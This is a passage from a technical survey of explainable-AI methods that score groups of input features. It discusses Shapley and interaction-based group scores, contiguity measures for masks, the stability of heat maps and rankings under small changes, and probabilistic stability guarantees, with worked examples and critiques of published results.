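where a, b and c equal 1 for features that are present and 0 for those that are absent. The Shapley value divides each product equally among its features. A and B together receive 1 from ab, ½ from ac, ½ from bc and two thirds of −2 from abc, which makes 2/3. The merged pair is one player out of two in abc, so it receives half of −2, and its total is 1. The two totals can differ only if some product combines at least two members of the group with at least one feature outside it. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* also breaks models into parts that depend on different sets of features, in order to compare attribution methods with one another.

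Agreement between a group and its members doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. Giving each region of the fixed heat map the sum of its pixels' scores makes the region agree exactly with its members. The loan applicants can again have different scores, because the group's score only has to equal the sum of its members' scores for each applicant separately.

### Groups that a model treats as a unit

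Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, score the group differently and so trace the conflict to a different cause. They describe a model's output as a sum of AND interactions and OR interactions. An AND interaction needs all its features, like the product filter for spam, while an OR interaction needs only one, like the either-or filter.

Their score for a group S counts only the interactions that include every member of S. If I(T) is the effect of the interaction among the features in T, the score is the sum of (|S|/|T|) · I(T) over all T that contain S. The sum of the members' Shapley values also includes shares of interactions that involve only some of the members, and these shares are exactly the difference between that sum and the group's score. This follows directly from the definition of the score, so it does not explain why the two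 differ.

The next table compares the three ways of scoring a group when all features equal 1 and every interaction is a product.

| Model | Group | Sum of members' scores | Group as one player | Whole-group interactions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + ac + bc − 2abc | A, B | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| ab | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ab | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The third row shows that adding one irrelevant feature reduces the score of Zheng et al. to zero. They list this property as an axiom, but it would be a serious problem for image segments, which nearly always contain some pixels the model ignores. The score reflects whether the model treats the features as a unit, so it is a poor measure of how much they contribute.

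The description of a model as interactions may not be unique. The model a + b can be described as two separate effects of 1, one per feature, or as an AND interaction plus an OR interaction, each with an effect of 1. One feature alone activates only the OR, and both features together activate both interactions. The group's score is 0 under the first description and 2 under the second. Zheng and colleagues look for the description with the smallest total size of effects, but the total is 2 for both.

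They regard the conflict as unavoidable and propose three measures of how far a group acts as a unit. Q(S) adds up the members' shares of all their interaction effects, ignoring signs, and gives the fraction that comes from interactions that include the whole group. For A and B in the vote, the interactions ab and abc include both members and contribute 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. The interactions ac and bc contribute ½ each, so Q = (7/3)/(10/3) = 0.7.

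R and R′ apply to one member at a time. R′ makes the same comparison as Q and is also 0.7 for A. R adds the signed effects first, so they can cancel. A's Shapley value of 1/3 is the sum of −1/6 from whole-group interactions and ½ from the rest, and R is the size of the first part divided by the sum of both sizes, which is ¼. A group can therefore look like a unit by one measure and not by another. Q, R and R′ are all calculated from the model and the group, not from an explanation, so the fixed heat map cannot score well on them.

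Zheng et al. trained networks to reproduce 20 sums of products whose interactions they knew. Groups that always appeared whole in these products had an average Q of 0.948, groups that only appeared in part had 0.013, and mixed cases had 0.590. This confirms that the measures can recover known interactions from a trained network, but not that people find high-scoring groups more useful.

For a language model that classified film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, had a Q of 0.425. These two phrases are selected examples, and the researchers picked only ten words per sentence as features, few enough to run the model on every subset.

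## Contiguity: whether a group's features lie together

Measuring contiguity requires only a group's mask and a rule for which features count as neighbours. In an image, two pixels are usually neighbours if they share an edge, so a pixel that isn't on the border has four. In a text, a word's neighbours are the words just before and after it. The measurement doesn't use the model, so a group can be perfectly contiguous and have nothing to do with the prediction.

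### Three measures on a small grid

Two features are in the same connected component if a path of neighbouring features within the group links them. The simplest measure of contiguity is the number of components, where 1 is best. Another is the share of the group's features in its largest component.

Total variation counts the pairs of neighbours that have one member in the group and the other outside it. If m(i, j) is the mask's value in row i and column j, total variation is the sum of

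|m(i, j) − m(i + 1, j)| + |m(i, j) − m(i, j + 1)|

over the whole grid, leaving out any term that would reach past the edge. A low value means that the group has a short boundary.

On a grid of 4 by 4 cells, the three measures give the following results.

| Group | Components | Share in largest component | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 2 by 2 block | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Four corner cells | 4 | ¼ | 8 |
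| Whole second row | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Diagonal from corner to corner | 4 | ¼ | 12 |
| All 16 cells | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The central block and the four corners both have a total variation of 8, although the block is a single piece and the corners are as scattered as four cells can be. Each cell of the block has two neighbours outside the block. Each corner cell has only two neighbours, because the image ends there, and both are outside the group. If the area beyond the border counted as outside the group, the corners would have a total variation of 16 and the block would still have 8.

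The number of components in the diagonal depends on the definition of a neighbour. It falls from four to one if cells that touch only at a corner count as neighbours.

In larger images, the border matters less, but the measures can still disagree. Two squares of 10 by 10 pixels with a one-pixel gap between them form two components and have a total variation of 80. Adding one pixel that bridges the gap reduces the number of components to one but leaves the total variation at 80. A region of 990 connected pixels plus ten isolated ones has 11 components, even though 99% of the group lies in the largest.

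As the last row of the table shows, a group that contains the whole image gets the best possible result on every measure but explains nothing. A square patch is also a single component whatever the image shows, so the patches that Kim and colleagues found to do best have a built-in advantage on any measure based on components.

### Total variation as a training penalty

Methods that learn a mask by gradient descent need a penalty that changes gradually with the mask. They can use total variation, because its formula also works for masks with values between 0 and 1, but not the number of components, which jumps from one whole number to the next.

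Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, use it this way. They train a small network to produce a mask for a given image, keeping the weights of the trained classifier fixed. The classifier must predict the same class for the masked image as for the original, with similar probabilities for all classes and similar activity in its internal layers. The prediction must also stay the same when random noise replaces everything outside the mask.

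The whole image would satisfy all these conditions, so three more penalties shape the mask. The first is the mask's total area. The second is the sum of |m − m²| over all pixels, which is zero only if every value is 0 or 1. Without it, a mask could lower its total variation by fading out gradually or by being ½ everywhere. The third is total variation. *EXP-CAM* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, explains that the area penalty alone often leaves scattered speckles, which they consider harder to interpret.

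For a photograph of an Entlebucher mountain dog, the method kept about 5% of the pixels, mostly on the dog, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. For a single otter, it kept about 2%, mainly the face and fur. For a photograph of several otters, it kept a separate region for each animal, so the penalty on disconnected masks does not rule them out. Without the area penalty, the mask grew to cover a whole object.

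These results are selected examples, and Suhail and colleagues don't report any measure of contiguity for them. They also chose the penalties' weights separately for each image. With the same classifier, the weight on total variation was 57 for one basketball photograph and 27 for another. How connected an explanation looks therefore depends partly on the weights they chose, so one solid region in a mask isn't evidence that the classifier relied on one solid region. In a photograph with more than one zucchini, the mask kept only one, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.89. That zucchini was enough for the prediction, but the mask doesn't show whether the classifier had also used the others.

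### Contiguity as a test of explanations

In *SSplain*, Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) use contiguity both as a penalty and as a test. Their classifier detects retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from images that show only the retina's blood vessels. Doctors look for unusually wide or twisted vessels, which form continuous stretches.

SSplain optimizes a mask to keep the classifier's output close to the correct diagnosis and the mask's total variation low. At most half of the vessel pixels, and no other pixels, can have a score above zero. Gradient descent can't easily enforce a limit on the number of pixels, so the method alternates between steps. One step improves the mask by gradient descent and ignores the limit. The next keeps the highest values, up to the limit, and sets the rest to zero. A separate step clips all values to the range from 0 to 1.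 An extra term pulls the results of the steps towards one another. The method runs for 50 rounds per image.

Sunger and colleagues test an explanation by starting from an empty image and inserting pixels in order of their scores, highest first. At each stage, they divide the size of the largest connected component by the size of the largest component in the full image. This ratio differs from the share of a group that lies in its largest component, because the denominator is the size of the full image's vessel network rather than the size of the group. A short unbroken stretch of vessel therefore gives a low ratio at first, and every explanation reaches 1 once all the pixels are inserted.

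Across 100 test images, SSplain had higher ratios than nine other methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. Removing the total variation penalty or the limit on pixels made the ratios worse. But the comparison favours SSplain, because it optimises something close to what the test measures and because, unlike most of the other methods, it cannot select pixels from the black background.

The formula in the appendix also uses an unusual rule for connecting pixels, linking two neighbours if their values differ. For a plain mask of ones and zeros on the 4 by 4 grid, the largest component would have three cells for both the central block and the four corners, so both would get the same ratio. Real vessels vary in brightness from pixel to pixel, which keeps most solid stretches connected, but the rule also links two vessel pixels across a one-pixel black gap, so small breaks do little to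 lower the ratio.

SSplain's results on measures it did not optimise support it better. Its top-ranked pixels matched the wide and twisted parts of the vessels more closely than the other methods' top pixels did. It also did best when Sunger and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy as they inserted or deleted the top pixels. But on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, two other methods beat it in the deletion test.

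### What experts prefer

None of these results involves people reading an explanation. The nearest evidence comes from segmentation, where the task is to outline a finding correctly rather than explain a prediction. *XFlow* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model for outlining disease in chest X-rays and compares it with an earlier one, ROSALIA, whose masks often contained stray fragments.

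One measure of contiguity is the number of components in the model's mask minus the number in the reference mask. Physicians usually draw a finding as one region but draw several if it appears in clearly separate places, so subtracting the reference count avoids penalising a model for doing the same. Over 1,141 cases, ROSALIA produced an average of 5.63 components too many and XFlow 1.71. Most of the excess components were specks smaller than 0.1% of the image. These specks made up only 2.6% of ROSALIA's mask area, so they would have little effect on a measure based on area.

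Three radiation oncologists then ranked the two models' masks and the reference mask for 95 cases, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference between the models, they chose XFlow about twice as often as ROSALIA. They preferred the reference mask to XFlow's only 1.15 times as often as they preferred XFlow's to the reference.

The specks may not explain why ROSALIA lost the comparison, because its masks were also less accurate. Their average intersection over union with the reference masks (the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number in either) was 0.621, compared with 0.703 for XFlow. To isolate the effect of fragmentation, a study would have to show experts the same mask with and without its specks.

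### The argument for contiguity

The argument for preferring contiguous groups is that people read connected regions more easily than scattered ones and that neighbouring features tend to be part of the same thing.

The first premise is plausible, since radiologists describe whole regions, not pixels. The oncologists' rankings are consistent with the premise but don't prove it. However, the premise is about how easy an explanation is to read, and an explanation that is easy to read may still be wrong.

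The second premise is clearly true of photographs. If an object fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, 96% of its pixels have all four neighbours inside the object. This is a good reason to expect a small connected group to lie within one object, but a weaker reason to expect one object to form a connected group. A criterion that marks down groups in several pieces relies on the latter.

The conclusion also doesn't fully follow from the premises. In the theory behind *Sum-of-Parts*, the right group contains the features that the model combines, wherever they are. Contiguity helps only to the extent that models tend to combine features that belong to one thing and lie together. Four cases show where that fails.

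A face detector might respond only if both eyes are visible. The correct group then contains both eyes, so it has two components, each with half the pixels. Splitting it into two contiguous groups would repeat the errors that came from scoring "urgent" and "transfer" separately. Adding the bridge of the nose would connect the eyes, but would also include pixels that don't affect the detector's output.

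**An object behind a post.** From where the photographer stood, a lamp post cuts the visible part of a bus in two. A group that covers all of the visible bus has two components, while a group that is connected because it includes the post has one, so the measure ranks the worse group higher. Subtracting the number of components in a reference outline, as Choi and colleagues do, would solve the problem here and for the eyes, but somebody has to draw the outline.

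In "She turned the offer down", "turned" and "down" together mean "rejected" but are separated by two words. They form two components with a total variation of 3, while "the offer" forms one component with a total variation of 2. Requiring contiguity would separate "turned" from "down", which gives it its meaning here. Treating grammatically linked words as neighbours would connect the phrase, but it would not connect "dangerous" and "die" in the Reddit comment, which are linked by emotional tone.

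The columns of a patient table have no natural order, so they have no natural neighbours. If the columns are ordered age, income, blood pressure, then a group made up of age and income forms one component. If someone sorts the columns alphabetically, blood pressure falls between them and the same group forms two components, although the data and the model haven't changed. Treating correlated columns as neighbours gives a definite answer, but the measure then describes correlation. Some columns do have a real order, such as a client's monthly payments, and for these the neighbours are well defined.

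The eyes and the bus need only a mild correction, such as allowing a few large pieces while still penalising specks. The other two cases are harder because the order of the words or columns is a poor guide to what belongs together. Position is a poor guide in some images too. For example, cosmologists treat scattered structures in maps of the universe's matter as one kind.

### Sparsity, compactness and continuity

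Sparsity means that an explanation uses few features. Sparsity and contiguity can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because the same methods often aim for both. An explanation that includes the whole image is contiguous but not sparse. Keeping every fourth pixel in every fourth row of a 224 by 224 image leaves only 6.25% of the pixels, but they form 3,136 components of one pixel each.

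*From Pixels to Perception* (2025) argues against selecting pixels one at a time because doing so can produce such evenly spaced masks. These masks can hide most of an image without hurting the model's predictions, presumably because the remaining pixels resemble the hidden ones around them. They are very sparse but do not show which part of the image mattered. The paper proposes hiding or keeping all the pixels of a perceptually meaningful region together.

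The two aims can also conflict. When Sunger and colleagues reduced the share of vessel pixels that SSplain could use from 50% to as little as 10%, its largest-component ratios fell. In a test on handwritten digits, Suhail and colleagues preferred their own masks, which kept 1–2% of the pixels (about 8 to 16 of 784), to another method's explanations, which typically included large contiguous parts of the digit. They preferred their masks because they were smaller, not because they were better connected.

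The word "compactness" adds to the confusion because researchers use it in different senses. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes it in a list of twelve desirable properties. There it means the size of the explanation, which is close to sparsity, whereas Suhail and colleagues use it for what their total variation penalty achieves.

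Nauta and colleagues use "continuity" for what Dai and colleagues call stability, the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations. Unlike contiguity, it doesn't depend on where features lie. Nauta and colleagues' review describes continuity as smoothness, whereas Sunger and colleagues use "smoothness" for masks whose pixels lie together. A method that returned the evenly spaced mask for every image would have perfect continuity, as the fixed heat map does, but every group would be in 3,136 pieces.

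## Stability of groups and scores under small changes

Researchers can test stability by changing the input, changing the random seed of the attribution method, or retraining the model, and then comparing the group masks, the scores, or the ranking of features by score. Kim and colleagues made stability a criterion for groups, but most researchers who measure it compare scores. For example, Dai and colleagues use "consistency" to mean the stability of scores under a new random seed. A prediction can also be stable, if it stays the same when features are added to a group.

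### A one-pixel shift

The usual way to compare two masks is intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a group is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and adding noise to the image makes the segmentation algorithm return the same square one pixel further to the right. The two masks share 90 pixels and together cover 110, so the IoU is 90/110, or about 0.82. The same shift gives a square of 100 by 100 pixels an IoU of 0.98 and a vertical line one pixel wide an IoU of 0, although hardly anyone would notice the line had moved. Small and thin groups therefore look less stable than large ones that shift by the same amount.

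If the change shifts the image, a good mask should shift with it. The second mask therefore has to be shifted back by the same amount before the two masks are compared. Otherwise, the comparison would penalise an algorithm for following the object and favour a fixed grid of patches.

### The local Lipschitz measure

For scores, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure in 2018 that looks for the worst small change to an input. If E(x) is the list of scores for input x, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares), the local Lipschitz measure is the largest value, or strictly the least upper bound, of

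‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

over all changes δ with a length of at most ε. A low value means that no nearby input has a very different explanation.

The gradient explanation of the product x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁). Changing the input by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the explanation by (δ₂, δ₁), so the ratio of the size of the explanation's change to the size of the input's change is 1 everywhere.

Scores are less stable for the loan model that approves incomes above $50,000, because the model's output jumps at that line. Income's score is 0 just below the line and 1 just above it. An applicant with $49,999 needs slightly more than one extra dollar to cross the line, so the measure is 1 per dollar. For an applicant one cent below the line, it is 100 per dollar. If ε is only 50 cents, the first applicant's value drops to 0 because no permitted change reaches the line.

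### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) excludes cases like the loan applicants. The benchmark compares the heat maps of an image and an altered copy only if the model gives both the same top class, because a heat map explains one particular prediction.

The condition that the prediction stay unchanged is not new. An overview of stability measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the original Lipschitz measure among those that impose it, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say the measure lacks it. Their benchmark also reports how many pairs meet the condition, which matters a great deal.

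They altered about 70,000 images from three collections in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. For four networks and four attribution methods, they compared the heat maps of the original and altered images using three measures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local averages, contrast and patterns in small windows. Rank agreement is the rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 means the same order and 0.5 means no relation. The third measure is the IoU of the 100 highest scores out of 150,528, with one score for each of a pixel's three colour values. The overall score is the average of the three.

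These are the results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. GradientSHAP approximates SHAP with gradients, and Grad-CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM++.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Top-100 IoU | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
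| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The methods came in the same order on the other two collections. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that LIME preserves the ranking of features comparatively well, even though its regions move. But the printed rank figures must be rescaled correlations, because the overall scores are the averages of the printed columns. LIME's 0.582 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.93 for Grad-CAM.

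Grad-CAM's lead may come from the fact that it in effect groups pixels. In a typical convolutional network, it scores a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges the result, so each cell is 32 pixels wide and small disturbances average out. LIME also scores groups, about 100 quickshift superpixels per image, but it was the least stable method. Quickshift may draw different regions in the altered image, and LIME also samples at random. The benchmark doesn't separate these two possible causes, but it shows that scoring groups doesn't guarantee stability.

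With LIME left out, the average overall score was 0.497 for rotations and shifts, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer that tests with noise alone make explanations look too stable. However, they compare the heat maps position by position, without rotating the second one back. A 15-degree rotation moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels, so a method would score lower even if its heat map rotated exactly with the image.

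The filter also removed most of the pairs. On average, 34.5% of pairs kept their prediction under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but only 1.0% did under compression, 0.8% under brighter light and 0.1% under the shift. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is therefore mainly between rotation and noise. One reason for the losses is that they did not train the networks further for the two collections other than ImageNet.

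Some of the published figures also conflict. The reported average share of pairs kept on ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest shares listed for the five alterations average 41%. Grad-CAM's overall score of 0.722 on ImageNet is an average over four networks, yet the lowest score reported for any of them is 0.790. The order of the methods is safer to rely on than the exact numbers.

### Harmless shifts in the top pixels

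The top-100 overlaps are low for every method. Integrated Gradients has an IoU of 0.06, which means only about 11 of its 100 highest scores remain in the top 100 after the alteration.

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue that measures such as top-k intersection exaggerate how unstable explanations are. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two heat maps have in common. It treats a high score that moves to the next pixel as completely lost, so random noise can look as damaging as an attack designed to change the explanation.

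To fix this, they also count near misses. They enlarge the first set of top pixels to include every pixel within w rows and w columns of one already in the set, then calculate what share of the second set falls inside. They also repeat the calculation with the two sets swapped. For the line that moved sideways by one pixel, w = 1 raises the overlap from 0 to 1. Before comparing rankings, they average each heat map over the same small windows.

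In one photograph of a flower, an attack reduced the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels to 0.14. With w = 2, the two new measures were 0.40 and 0.62. On ImageNet, the average overlap for Integrated Gradients under random noise was 0.26, which rose to 0.71 with w = 3.

Kamath and colleagues also found that the top pixels often cluster in one small area when an image has several important parts. They therefore propose choosing the highest-scoring pixel, ruling out its neighbours, and repeating this with the remaining pixels. Spreading out the pixels this way and using w = 2 gave overlaps of 0.95 and 0.93 for the flower.

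Wide windows also raise the overlap between unrelated heat maps. With w = 3, each pixel's window is a 7 by 7 square of 49 pixels. If 1,000 pixels are far enough apart, their windows cover 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so almost any other set of pixels would fall inside them. This is more likely when the top pixels are spread out. A high overlap therefore means little without knowing how much two unrelated heat maps would overlap.

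A survey gives the new measure only weak support. Participants saw the heat maps for a flower before and after a disturbance, and Kamath et al. counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with the measure for w = 3. But they counted every answer as agreement unless the participant preferred the original heat map, so the 70% includes anyone who saw no difference between the maps.

### Averaging within superpixels

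If a grouped explanation gives every pixel its region's average score, moving a high score from one pixel to another within the region before averaging doesn't change the explanation.

*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to compare heat maps from separately trained networks. Suppose two networks give four pixels the scores (5, 1, 3, 3) and (1, 5, 3, 1). The differences are 4, −4, 0 and 2, so the distance is √36 = 6. Averaging the scores within the first pair of pixels and within the last pair gives (3, 3, 3, 3) for the first network and (3, 3, 2, 2) for the second, and the distance falls to √2, or about 1.4.

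Averaging over a fixed partition cannot increase the distance. It replaces each pixel's difference with the average difference in its group. The squared distance falls by the variance of the differences within each group times the group's size, summed over the groups. In the example, this sum is 2 × 16 + 2 × 1 = 34, so the squared distance falls from 36 to 2. Gong and colleagues use the same argument to bound how much a heat map can change when one training example changes.

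The theorem holds for any partition, including random groups or one group that contains the whole image, so it gives no reason to prefer superpixels. Averaging also makes the heat maps of different images more similar, which is not an improvement.

Gong and colleagues trained two networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks with the same architecture from different software packages. In both cases, using superpixels greatly increased the structural similarity between the two networks' heat maps.

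To check how averaging affected faithfulness, the researchers removed pixels from 200 ImageNet photographs in order of their scores, highest first. The sooner the predicted probability falls, the better the scores. With plain gradients, the probability averaged 14.0% over the whole process for single pixels, 13.8% for superpixels, 23.0% for the same number of random groups and 21.4% for square patches. When they instead inserted pixels into a blank image, where higher is better, the averages were 54.2% for single pixels, 62.9% for superpixels, 42.9% for random groups and 58.0% for squares. Random groups therefore made the explanation less faithful, while superpixels did little or no harm here. With Integrated Gradients, superpixels did somewhat worse than single pixels at removal, averaging 13.4% compared with 11.3%.

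Between 1,000 and 2,000 groups per image worked well, or about 25 to 50 pixels per group in a 224 by 224 image. Very large superpixels reduced both structural similarity and faithfulness. The theorem is about distance, so this result doesn't contradict it.

The theorem also assumes that both heat maps use the same groups. Two networks can share a segmentation because it depends only on the image. If the image changes, the boundaries may change too, and the guarantee no longer applies. Gong and colleagues leave changes to the input for future work.

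### Groups of dependent columns

In tabular data, grouping can stabilise Shapley values for a different reason. A common version of SHAP handles a missing column by filling it with values from other rows. Suppose two columns are nearly identical and average zero. One model computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes 2x₁, so their predictions are almost the same for every real row. For a row in which both columns equal 3, the columns score 3 and 3 under the first model and 6 and 0 under the second, but the pair scores 6 under both.

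Another version of SHAP fills the missing column with values that fit the known ones. It gives each column a score of about 3 under both models, because each column can be predicted from the other. These scores are stable, but for the second model they give half the credit to a column it doesn't use.

Adding up the scores of a group's members does not always bring stability. Suppose three columns contain only 1 and −1, each half of the time. The first two are always equal, and the third is independent of them. The model

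x₃(1 − x₁x₂)

outputs 0 for every possible row, just like a model that ignores its input. But filling in the first two columns separately creates rows in which they differ, and for those the output is not 0. For a row with x₃ = 1, the Shapley values are −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3, so the first two columns add up to −1/3. If the pair counts as one player, the two columns always stay together and every score is 0, as it should be.

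More generally, suppose the groups are statistically independent and each counts as a single player. Then combining one group's values from one row with another group's values from a second row never creates an implausible row. The two versions of SHAP therefore agree, and two models with similar predictions on real data have similar group scores.

Real groups are rarely fully independent, so this guarantee is an ideal case. Correlations alone are also not enough to find suitable groups, because they can miss dependence. If a column's values are spread symmetrically around zero, its correlation with its own square is zero, even though the column completely determines the square.

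### Reliable sets with an unreliable order

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study how much of a feature ranking stays the same when the attribution method involves randomness. They explain each input 50 times to estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The separation between two features is one minus the IoU of the areas under their two curves, so it is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. They require a separation of at least 0.9, which for two bell curves of equal width means averages at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

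A ranking is reliable down to position k if all of the top k features are separated from one another. For a group to be reliable, every feature inside it must be separated from every feature outside it, but the order within the group doesn't matter.

They tested the group condition with LIME and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 50 cases from a dataset called Churn. The top six features qualified as a group in about 60% of the cases, but the top four qualified in only about 30%. So in at least about 30% of the cases, the top six stood apart from the rest but the top four did not, which means at least one of the top four overlapped with the fifth or sixth. In those cases, showing a reader all six features without an order would be more honest than showing the first four.

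Larger groups don't always help. On another dataset, about mobile phones, few groups of any size qualified. Conti and colleagues also warn that good separation, like other kinds of agreement between runs, doesn't prove faithfulness. SHAP had a separation of 1 throughout on two of the four datasets because its scores hardly varied between runs.

### When an explanation should change

A model can make the same prediction for a different reason after a small change to its input. The either-or spam filter outputs 1 for a message that contains "lottery", and still outputs 1 if "jackpot" replaces that word. A faithful explanation has to move all the credit from one word to the other. A test that expects the same explanation whenever the prediction stays the same would count this as instability.

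The same problem arises when the top class stays the same but the model becomes much less certain of it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest also excluding pairs for which the model's confidence changes too much. That would help with photographs, but not with the spam filter, whose output is exactly the same for both messages.

One response is to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. Conti and colleagues report that in 2022 Agarwal and others criticised the Lipschitz measure for assuming that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs and for ignoring what happens inside the model. They proposed dividing the relative change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's output or in its internal representations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output).

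Dividing by the change in output solves the problem with the loan applicants, because the score for income and the model's decision both change by 1, however close the two incomes are. For the spam filter, the change in output is zero, so the ratio takes its worst possible value. Dividing by the change in internal representations may work better there, since a network could process the two words differently before it reaches the same answer. But the result then depends on the choice of layer, and a large internal change would keep the ratio low for any change in the explanation, including a wrong one.

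Whether differences between retrained models matter depends on what the explanation is for. Gong and colleagues accept that they matter less to someone who is debugging one network, because the heat map should describe that network. They matter more to a researcher who wants to learn which part of the eye shows signs of anaemia. Similarly, an auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses a particular column needs the separate scores of 6 and 0, even if another model with the same predictions would have 3 and 3. Someone who only wants to know how much the information in the two columns contributes to the prediction can use the group's score of 6, which is the same for both models.

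## Stability of the prediction when features are added to a group

Some researchers use "stability" for a property of predictions, not of masks or scores. They run the model on a single group, with all other features set to zero, and then reveal a few more features of the same input. The group is stable if the predicted class stays the same.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, argue that a convincing explanation should contain enough evidence that adding more features does not change the prediction. In one of their examples, an image classifier was 98.72% confident that a photograph showed a goldfish, and 95.86% confident when it received only the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores. Revealing one more patch changed its prediction to "axolotl", with 55.14% confidence.

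### Hard and soft stability

Let g be the mask of a group and r a whole number, called the radius. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, write Δᵣ(g) for the set of all masks that include every feature in g and at most r others. The set includes g itself, because adding nothing also counts. (Jin also led the work on the FIX benchmark.)

A group g has hard stability at radius r if the model predicts the same class for every mask in Δᵣ(g) as for g alone. Soft stability is a matter of degree, measured by the stability rate τᵣ, the share of masks in Δᵣ(g) for which the model predicts that class. Hard stability is equivalent to a rate of 1.

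Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive if they contain "good" and negative if they also contain "not". In the review "This is not a good film", the group containing only "good" leaves five words to add. Δ₁ therefore has six masks, including the one that adds nothing, and only the mask that adds "not" changes the prediction. The stability rate at radius 1 is 5/6, or 0.83. At radius 2, five of the 16 masks contain "not", and the rate falls to 11/16, or 0.69. At radius 5, half of the 32 masks contain "not", and the rate is 0.5. This group does not have hard stability even at radius 1. The group containing "not" and "good" has hard stability at every radius, because no other word in the review affects the prediction.

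The example also shows that a group can be fairly stable while its prediction is wrong for the whole input. "Good" alone leads to "positive", but the whole review is negative. Both definitions compare the prediction after features are added only with the group's own prediction, so Xue and colleagues separately require that the group alone lead to the same class as the whole input. They call this "consistency", which is another meaning of the word.

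### Estimating the stability rate

In the main image experiments, each group has 49 of 196 patches, which leaves 147 to add. This gives 10,879 possible masks at radius 2 and 19,201,484 at radius 4, so Jin and colleagues estimate the stability rate from a random sample of masks.

The user first chooses an acceptable error ε and an acceptable risk δ that the error will be larger. The number of samples N must be at least

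ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. The procedure then runs the model on the group alone and records the class. For each sample, it draws the number of features to add, from 0 to r, with probabilities proportional to the number of masks of each size. It picks that many features at random from outside the group and runs the model again. The estimate is the share of the N runs that return the recorded class. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ.

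An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* uses a photograph of a cardoon, a relative of the artichoke, as an example. The researchers took a group of patches selected by SHAP and sampled 150 masks, each adding at most four patches to it. The prediction stayed "cardoon" for 145 of them (96.7%), and some of the others changed it to "artichoke". The true rate is therefore at least 86.7%, with 90% confidence.

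The number of samples doesn't depend on the model or on how many features the input has. Increasing precision by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number from 150 to 14,979, while increasing confidence by reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it only from 150 to 265.

Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability. If the model predicts the recorded class for every sample, ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) samples are enough, which is only 22 when ε and δ are 0.1. But the guarantee is much weaker than the term "hard stability" implies, because it allows up to 10% of the additions to change the prediction, which at radius 4 could be 1.9 million masks.

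Suppose a single patch outside the group changes the prediction whenever it is added. The group then has no hard stability, yet its stability rate at radius 4 is 97.3%, because few additions include that patch. More than half the time, the 22 samples would all miss it. Testing all 147 patches one by one is a better way to check for a single decisive patch, and it takes about as many runs as the standard sample.

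A large radius can also be misleading, because it is well above the number of patches a typical mask adds. At a radius of 4, about 97% of the masks add exactly four patches, since there are far more ways to add four than three. At a radius of 100, a typical mask adds only about 74 of the 147 patches, because sets of about half the patches are the most numerous. Beyond a radius of about 90, the stability rate hardly changes. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem, which is to calculate a separate rate for each exact number of added features and report the lowest.

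### The earlier certificates

Xue et al. wanted a guarantee without exceptions but could not check every addition, so they changed the model to limit how much any one feature can affect its prediction. Their method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), makes many copies of the input and keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, setting it to zero otherwise. The new prediction is the average of the original model's outputs on these copies.

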